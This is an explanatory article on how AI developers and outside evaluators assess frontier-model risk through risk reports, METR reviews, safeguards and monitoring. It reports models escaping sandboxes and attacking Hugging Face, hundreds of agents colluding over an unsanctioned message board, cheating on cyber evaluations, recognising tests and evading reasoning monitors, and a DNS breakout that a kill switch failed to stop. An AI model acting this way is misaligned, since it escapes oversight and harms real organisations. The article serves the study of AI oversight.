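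In OpenAI's own test, which was based on the Hugging Face attack, Astra had never tried to break into off-limits systems. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI tested for a failure it had just experienced, while AISI tested for a related one in a different setting. The difference is the best argument from 2026 for outside testing, since an in-house unit will naturally concentrate on the failures it already knows about. AISI has the same difficulty to some extent. It found information from earlier incidents valuable for this kind of work, and it considers detecting entirely new failures an unsolved problem.

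OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its findings on 28 September. OpenAI already knew about such behaviour, because its system card described outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks. Socket objected in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement had left out the results of these evaluations.

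The findings did not stop the launch. OpenAI may have considered them tolerable because the public model runs with its classifiers on, and AISI acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour. AISI added that isolation and monitoring may also be necessary, and that both could become less reliable as models improve. Whether OpenAI strengthened either because of the test is not documented.

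### When a test reaches real systems

Elicitation often means removing a model's safeguards, and a model that escapes the test environment without them is more dangerous than the version the public can use.

Such barriers failed several times in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cyber evaluations. Help Net Security reported that a misconfiguration had left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet.

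AISI had a similar failure. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and Sol took some. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day, 4 August.

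OpenAI said that AISI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers for the test and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack but had not specified how they could use the open internet. AISI identified this omission as a possible cause.

On 21 July, AISI had already reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by doing something forbidden or out of scope. Sol tried in 12.6% of cases, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A model that breaks the rules of a simulation to reach its goal may do the same on a real network if it can get access to one.

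When a contractor provides the test environment, a developer that supplies a model without safeguards should still check the barriers before the test begins, because it usually knows better than anyone else what the model might attempt. Anthropic had a particular duty to check because it was running its own evaluations, even though someone else had provided the environment.

More of the blame falls on the tester in AISI's case, since AISI chose to allow internet access and wrote the instructions. The developers still share some of the blame, because a well-aligned model shouldn't need an explicit instruction to leave real people alone. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations and acknowledged that work remained.

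Suppose Heron's developer sent a contractor a version of the model that answers every question about pathogens. The transfer would carry many of the risks of a small release, so it would make sense for the unit to review it like one, even though its purpose is to make the eventual launch safer.

### Reviewing the developer's argument

An outsider can also review the developer's assessment without testing the model. In Heron's case, a tester would run a new laboratory trial, while a reviewer would read the unit's account of 11 successes against 8 and decide whether it supported the finding. A reviewer can consider evidence that outsiders could not gather, such as records of how staff use a model, but has to start from the case the developer chooses to make.

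METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered this risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed.

The next review went into more detail. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. It also saw a draft of the criticism by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it had two major objections to the reasoning:

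- Anthropic's tests for misalignment may have been weaker than they looked, because the model could recognise that it was in a test. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.
- Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. It relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new abilities.

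METR also acknowledged that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence isn't available before a launch, which limits how well such reviews can inform launch decisions.

METR dropped one objection and downgraded others after Anthropic supplied more information in their private exchanges. Anthropic also disclosed that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. This disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

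METR reviewed February and March versions of the report and expected Anthropic to make the public version consistent with the March one (METR, 2026). The outside review may well have improved the report, but it came too late to affect the launch.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about automating AI research. METR again objected to using a staff survey as evidence. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

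METR later found such a speed-up at Anthropic after spending 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, rather than testing a model or reviewing a report. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As of October 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

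METR also reported that employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves the same scepticism METR had shown towards Anthropic's surveys. The estimate from benchmark scores is better evidence.

In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its development that it could attribute to AI. METR's estimate is compatible with that finding, since it is just under a doubling and AI accounts for only part of it, but the margin looks thin.

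Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder to check. His reason for the redactions was that fully explaining the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

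### Evaluators inside the company

METR pointed out in its report on Sol that if later models misbehave less, they may be safer, or they may have learned to avoid detection. Ordinary testing before a launch cannot show which is true, and METR thought outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI that included working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

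Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that each partner expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard, because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for its work.

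The companies and evaluators then argued about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. But unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

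On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce a month later, and the terms vary a good deal.

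| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | Who controls publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's test of Sol, June 2026 | The model, its reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, lowest tier | Material for narrow reviews | Anthropic has to give permission |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | METR, apart from limited redactions, which it can describe and dispute in public |
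| Four assessors inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Model versions, code, training data and monitoring systems, as each task requires | OpenAI's stated practice is to redact confidential information, and assessors can disclose major redactions |

OpenAI gave each organisation a different task, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing models during training. Its work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its role closer to a consultant's, but it will also publish its findings.

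The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

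Mowshowitz welcomed the four organisations and their projects but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge. That seems right. A narrow task may be enough to check a particular safety claim, but outsiders often learn from casual conversations which claims need checking. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

Three dismissals in October, whatever the reason for them, may also have made OpenAI's staff hesitant to tell outside assessors anything that isn't in the official documents. The company said the three employees had breached its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that.

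Giving outside testers wider access does not give them a vote on launches. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it wrote that the safety of its models remained its own responsibility. METR's team can publish an unwelcome warning, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide how to respond.

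## The documents the units produce

Executives who approve a launch and outsiders who check one both rely largely on the assessment unit's documents. OpenAI began in 2023 with a scorecard that graded a model on each danger. Anthropic, and then OpenAI, moved to a pair of reports, one on what a model can do and one on whether its safeguards are good enough. In 2026 Anthropic switched to a periodic report that covers many models. The public mostly reads system cards.

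| Document | Written by | Read by | Used to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scorecard (OpenAI, 2023) | Preparedness team | Safety Advisory Group (SAG), leadership and board | Whether OpenAI can release a model or develop it further |
| Capability Report (Anthropic, 2024; OpenAI, 2025) | Assessment staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) at Anthropic; SAG at OpenAI | Whether a model has reached a threshold |
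| Safeguards Report (same dates) | Assessment staff | The same people | Whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| Risk Report (Anthropic, 2026) | Anthropic's subject experts | Chief executive and RSO, then the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, staff and the public | Whether the benefits of the models justify their risks |
| System card | The developer's staff | The public | Nothing; it explains a launch the company has already approved |

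### The scorecard

OpenAI's 2023 scorecard graded a model as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In persuasion, a medium model could write something as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, while a critical one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI admitted that its levels from medium upwards were speculative.

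A model got two grades in each category. Staff first tested versions without safeguards, including some fine-tuned for the misuse in question. They then ran the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. Different rules applied to the two grades:

- If a model was high or critical before safeguards, OpenAI had to tighten security so that nobody could steal it.
- OpenAI could release a model only if it was medium or low after safeguards.
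- OpenAI could develop a model further only if it was high or lower after safeguards, although work to make it safer could continue.

One bad category was enough to trigger a rule, because abilities don't all improve at the same rate.

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o shows the scorecard in use. It rates the model low risk in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline medium in persuasion. OpenAI compared the model's political writing with articles by professionals and found it more persuasive in three of twelve cases, but not overall. The highest-risk category set the overall grade, so GPT-4o was rated medium and OpenAI could release it.

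This system is useful because anyone who knows the grades can work out what the company must do, but a grade doesn't show how close a model was to the grade above or below. GPT-4o only just reached medium, and a model that only just missed high would also have been graded medium.

OpenAI also promised that qualified outsiders would audit the scorecard tests by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promises to arrange outside testing of a model's capabilities only if it thinks a launch warrants deeper tests and if such testing is available and feasible.

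### Why one grade became two reports

In version 2, OpenAI dropped what it called the "flawed approach" of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model. For example, Heron, the invented model from the opening section, answers expert questions about pathogens when tested without safeguards, so it is graded high. After refusal training, it declines the same questions, fails the test and is graded low, even though someone with a working jailbreak could still get every answer it gave the first time.

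OpenAI had tried to account for this in 2023 by telling testers to look for the worst known case in the safeguarded model too. But test scores still don't reflect protections outside the model, such as banning suspicious accounts or checking customers' identities, which can also stop an attacker.

Version 1 of Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance, but the company found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also worried that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger a warning too early. In October 2024 it introduced the Capability Report and the Safeguards Report, expecting that a document with all the evidence would give decision makers a fuller picture and make useful criticism easier to get. OpenAI adopted both reports six months later and credited Anthropic.

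Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required staff to argue in a Capability Report that the model was far enough below the threshold. They also had to explain why the tests came out as they did and check that a low score reflected the model's ability rather than a fault in the test.

The Safeguards Report on misuse had to make a longer argument. Staff had to cover:

- **Threats:** the ways an attacker could use the deployed model to cause a catastrophe.
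- **Layers:** a series of defences, each designed to catch attempts that got past the others.
- **Attacks:** tests showing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently.
- **Repairs:** evidence that the company would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough.
- **Monitoring:** what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable after launch.
- **Exceptions:** how the company would control vetted users with fewer restrictions, and partners who ran the model on their own systems.

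A separate Safeguards Report dealt with theft of the weights. Anthropic expected that meeting the security standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees.

Anthropic set no pass mark for the attack tests. A company that detects and fixes jailbreaks within hours can tolerate more of them than one that takes weeks, so a fixed number would mean little by itself. Anthropic also warned in the policy that a model with published weights might never pass, because users could probably remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

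In OpenAI's version, the first report needs less argument because the SAG draws the conclusion from the test results. In the Safeguards Report, staff match each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it. They also give evidence of how well those safeguards work, assess the residual risk and state the limits of their information. OpenAI suggests measuring how much effort testers need to find a jailbreak, how long the company takes to fix one, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

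Many of these safeguards carry over from one launch to the next, and OpenAI expects most launches to need few new ones. Reusing them saves a lot of work, but it can also repeat a mistake from an old Safeguards Report.

The change made the rules harder for outsiders to apply, because deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk takes more judgement than checking whether a score is "Medium or below". It was still worth making, since a clear rule gives little protection if it relies on a score that measures the wrong thing.

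### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI used the new approach in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. The company treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The capability evidence was therefore inconclusive, as it was for Heron. OpenAI took the cautious reading, so the launch depended on the argument about safeguards. The system card describes a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model reasoned about the content to judge whether an answer was dangerous enough to block. OpenAI could also suspend or ban users.

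Under the 2023 method, only the refusals would reliably have lowered the second grade. The monitor and the bans might have stopped more attackers, but a test that puts questions directly to the model would not have measured their effect. With a Safeguards Report, OpenAI could take each protection into account and test it separately.

OpenAI published the system card but kept the two reports internal. Readers could see which protections the company relied on, but not everything the SAG had seen when it judged them.

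### Inside a Risk Report

Each of Anthropic's Capability Reports covered one model at one moment. The Risk Reports that replaced them cover all of its public models, as well as internal models that pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, a description of its safeguards, and an assessment of the risk that remains. The company must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. If it thinks a model poses significant risk, it must acknowledge this even when rivals' models are just as dangerous.

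A Risk Report is also a mild commitment by Anthropic either to keep its safeguards as described or to disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. System cards share some of this material, as GovAI notes, but Risk Reports also assess overall risk.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August. The August report is 186 pages long, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists three threats from the report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Rud.is counts four by separating known chemical and biological weapons from new ones.

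**Misalignment.** Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The argument about misalignment is the most formal of the three. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February, illustrates the method with three numbered claims. The first is about what to expect before testing, given how earlier models behaved and what training rewards. The second is that tests found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The third is that the model could not have undermined those tests.

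Numbering the claims helps a critic show exactly where the argument is weak. For instance, METR's doubts about whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals apply to the third claim. If that claim fails, the clean test results in the second are much weaker evidence, and Anthropic has to rely on its expectations from earlier models.

**Automated research.** Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

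Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "low" but was less confident than in February, partly because its best tests had become too easy and no longer showed the limits of what the models could do. The rating alone does not show this drop in confidence.

Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The gap affected 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it also saw an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

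The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, which did not cover the contractors' platforms. Anthropic therefore corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low", and it deserves credit for doing so publicly. The report's argument about filters was careful, but it failed because nobody had checked that the filters were on everywhere.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of the most serious harms was still low, though higher than in February. Axios reported that the company had no plan to release Model 2 and was not slowing development broadly. Thezvi suggested that the model might be too specialised to release, or too dangerous. The best argument for this kind of document is that it can cover models like Model 2, which might never get a system card if they never launch.

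Under this schedule, reports can be out of date when they are published. The report covered events up to 15 July, 30 days before publication, which was the longest gap the policy allows. Claude Opus 5 came out after that cutoff. Thezvi thought a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but had become quite a long time.

When an existing risk report doesn't cover a new model, Anthropic can publish a separate report on that model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report made claims only about Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic therefore published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it announced the model. Three days later, Anthropic corrected the update to make clear that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Readers of the first version could have thought the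 monitoring was better tested than it was.

### What stays inside the company

Anthropic's 2025 policy created several levels of access to the same findings. Below the executives, the board and the Trust, some staff saw a version with minimal redactions, and employees with regular clearance saw a summary. The public got a summary when a model launched. If Anthropic kept a model private, it expected to share the details with the US government instead.

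OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. For major launches, it promises to publish an account of the testing, the results in each category and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI adds information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

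A system card can be accurate and still omit the information a critic most needs. For instance, Anthropic's internal Capability Report already included the elicitation gaps that the company admitted to in October 2024, and those gaps affect how much weight a low score deserves.

Risk Reports narrow the gap because Anthropic publishes the report itself, with redactions. It must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason, such as legal duties, privacy, trade secrets or public safety. Anthropic showed the full text of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) to its Alignment Stress-Testing team, to technical employees more broadly and to METR, and asked METR and the stress-testing team whether the redactions were appropriate.

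Unless the Trust asks for one, version 3.4 requires an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the redactions are so heavy that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic could therefore redact a report on a model with dangerous biology skills just as heavily without needing an outside review, provided the model hadn't crossed that threshold and the Trust didn't request one.

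### Grading the reports

Most comparisons of developers, including the 2025 scoring of twelve companies, grade the companies' frameworks. A framework contains promises, so a company can score well and still report its tests badly. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies.

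STREAM asks whether a developer has explained:

- which threat a test is relevant to
- how the test works and how staff score it
- what they did to elicit the model's best performance
- how the model performed
- how people or other baselines performed
- how the results led to the company's conclusion

xAI's card for Grok 4.20 would get a mixed result on these criteria. It gives a human baseline for practical virology but doesn't explain how its one-sentence overall finding follows from the scores. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does better in biology, since it compares each result with a threshold set in advance.

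STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, so a weak test can do well if the company describes it fully. Someone still has to judge the argument. METR did this for Anthropic's February report, objecting that the staff survey had a small sample, overly coarse questions and problematic framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood in April and another that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

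Anyone can check whether a unit's report came out on time, compare its ratings with the previous ratings, and look for figures that contradict each other. Researchers can also attack the public version of a model to see whether its safeguards hold up as the company claims.

Readers outside the company usually can't repeat the most important tests, because those need a version of the model without safeguards. They also can't tell how hard the staff tried to elicit a dangerous ability unless the company discloses it. A low score after two days' work looks the same in a table as a low score after two months.

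Omissions are even harder to detect. Readers of the February Risk Report could not have learned that the filters were off on the contractors' platforms, because nobody writing it had thought to look there. The Next Web reports that a second failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026, after Anthropic received an outside tip.

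## From measuring capabilities to judging safeguards and misalignment

Developers' first safety frameworks mainly covered what a model could do, such as help make a weapon or break into a network. By the end of 2026, assessment staff also had to judge whether the safeguards around a capable model would hold and whether the model would act against its instructions. Those two questions are much harder to answer. OpenAI's monitoring was still not adequate for them in July 2026, when the company's own agents broke out of a test and attacked another company.

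| Date | Developer | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Requires a separate report on whether safeguards are good enough |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Covers models that deliberately deceive their overseers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adopts safeguards reports, drops persuasion and lists defences against a misaligned model |
| Summer 2025 | Anthropic | Writes its first sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
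| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds manipulation |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind and Meta | Google adds a level for evading human oversight; Meta adds loss of control |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Proposes safety documentation as a condition for continuing frontier training runs |

### OpenAI's new list of dangers

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI set five conditions for tracking a danger closely. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do with older tools. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

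Persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which counts casualties and economic damage, and OpenAI thought many persuasion problems needed society-wide solutions. The decision follows from the definition, but the definition leaves out many harms. For example, a chatbot that swung an election might kill nobody and do no measurable economic damage. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation to its framework five months later, though it still calls that level exploratory. OpenAI has also covered harmful manipulation since May 2026, but in its separate framework for meeting legal requirements.

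OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of Research Categories, which staff study without setting a High or Critical level. It argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and that anyone trying to build a weapon faces physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material.

OpenAI's 2023 category of model autonomy combined several dangers from the AI itself. OpenAI kept one of them, AI that speeds up AI research, as a tracked danger. It moved self-replication and long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without direction) to the research list because it did not yet understand well enough how they would lead to severe harm. It also added to that list "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real conditions, and undermining safeguards. Both affect whether an assessment can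 be trusted.

A bad result in these areas mostly affects a launch indirectly. If assessors suspected that Heron, the invented model from the opening section, was sandbagging on biology tests, they would have to test it in a way that overcame the sandbagging or assume a cautiously high score.

### How each company argues about misalignment

OpenAI treats misalignment mainly as something to guard against once a model is dangerous for another reason. Version 2 of the framework lists five arguments that staff could make to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm:

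- **Autonomy:** the model can't carry out the harmful task by itself.
- **Values:** it applies human values in new situations, without instructions.
- **Instructions:** it follows its instructions consistently, and they rule out the harm.
- **Oversight:** people and other AI systems watch what it does and can stop it.
- **Architecture:** the system around it gives it no means to do the harm.

The autonomy argument was enough for weak models, but by 2026 the best ones could work for hours without help. The arguments from values and instructions depend on the model's inclinations. Only oversight and architecture could still protect people from a model trying to cause harm, and both involve a lot of security engineering.

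Google DeepMind started by testing whether a model could scheme successfully, not whether it would. Its 2025 tests measured stealth and situational awareness. This approach lets assessors use familiar methods, and they don't need to know whether a model would scheme as long as it can't. It is much less useful once a model might be able to scheme, a point Google reached with Gemini 4 Argon.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop "an affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic tied this commitment to the threshold for a model that could automate an entry-level researcher's work. It wrote its pilot sabotage report that summer, before it had found any model to be over that threshold. A sabotage report ends with a level of risk, such as "very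 low", rather than a finding that the model is above or below a threshold. This format suits the subject, but it means no particular conclusion automatically triggers a stronger safeguard.

### Why inclination is harder to test

One success proves that a model can do something, but showing that it won't do something is different, because the model also has to behave well in situations nobody has tested.

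Suppose Heron completes 1,000 test tasks without once leaving the computer systems it has permission to use. If its true rate of breaking out is p, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p) to the power of 1,000. That chance falls below 5% only when p is above about 0.3%, so the results are compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000. At that rate, Heron would break out about 3,000 times if customers gave it a million similar tasks. Assessors would need about three million clean tests to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

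Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that Heron behaves the same way in both. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a problem with the first assumption. During limited use inside the company, a model OpenAI had trained for very long tasks failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

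*OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that staff had used the model on open-ended problems. OpenAI credits the model's mathematical work with leading to a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The persistence that made the model good at such problems also gave it more chances to do something undesirable. A test that lasts an hour can't show what a model will try on the second day of a hard problem. OpenAI sensibly built new tests from the failures before restoring limited access, but it could write those tests only because it had already let the model run.

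The other assumption fails if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He thinks it is safe to assume that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested.

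Showing "more signs" of recognising tests doesn't mean a model always recognises them, and a model that does may behave no differently as a result. But assessors can't tell from the test alone whether its behaviour changed. He also seems right to argue that OpenAI is losing ground when a new model merely matches the old one's alignment scores, since the tests become more misleading over time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

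In July 2026, several OpenAI models in a cyber evaluation escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to work in, and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. According to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from the campaign group Not For Private Gain, the models got out through a previously unknown flaw and then combined several others. The group dates the start of the problem to two months earlier, when models learned to exploit their training environment.

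After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

No user had asked for an attack, so measures such as refusals and account bans would not have helped. The agents needed reliable boundaries and monitoring. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all the other runs in which models could use tools. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the model that escaped went unmonitored because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin,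 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI had foreseen this danger, but its safeguard requirements were too narrow. Fifteen months earlier, version 2 of the framework had warned, in its entry on High cyber capability, that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. That version required safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", but an evaluation doesn't obviously count as deployment. It covers models still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that they might pose a severe risk.

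Anthropic made a similar mistake when it left its biological filters turned off on its contractors' platforms. In both cases, staff had put serious work into a safeguard without checking that it covered every place where the models ran. Someone needed to compare each safeguard's coverage with a complete list of the models' activities, because testing the safeguard harder would not have revealed the gap.

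### Monitoring and pauses

OpenAI first paused all work by frontier models in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release gave OpenAI time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring.

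In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. As with launches under Anthropic's 2024 policy, people who want to continue have to show that doing so is safe.

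In August, OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement also covers every other use with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors (running the models rather than updating them). Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" is an overstatement, because the 20% doesn't apply to all of the company's computing.

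OpenAI then replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack with the new system switched on. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is a comfortable margin, but the replay was an easy test because OpenAI knew what the system had to find.

A harder case came on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and reached the live internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, the kill switch apparently failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

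The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. The September escape did far less damage than the July one, and OpenAI noticed it quickly, but it showed that two months of work on isolating the models had left at least one hole.

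OpenAI has since introduced a central switch called Control Room. According to The Insider, every research task gets its own identifier, and the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer. If staff or the monitor stops a task, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the models can't produce anything until it is working again. OpenAI applied this rule first to frontier research.

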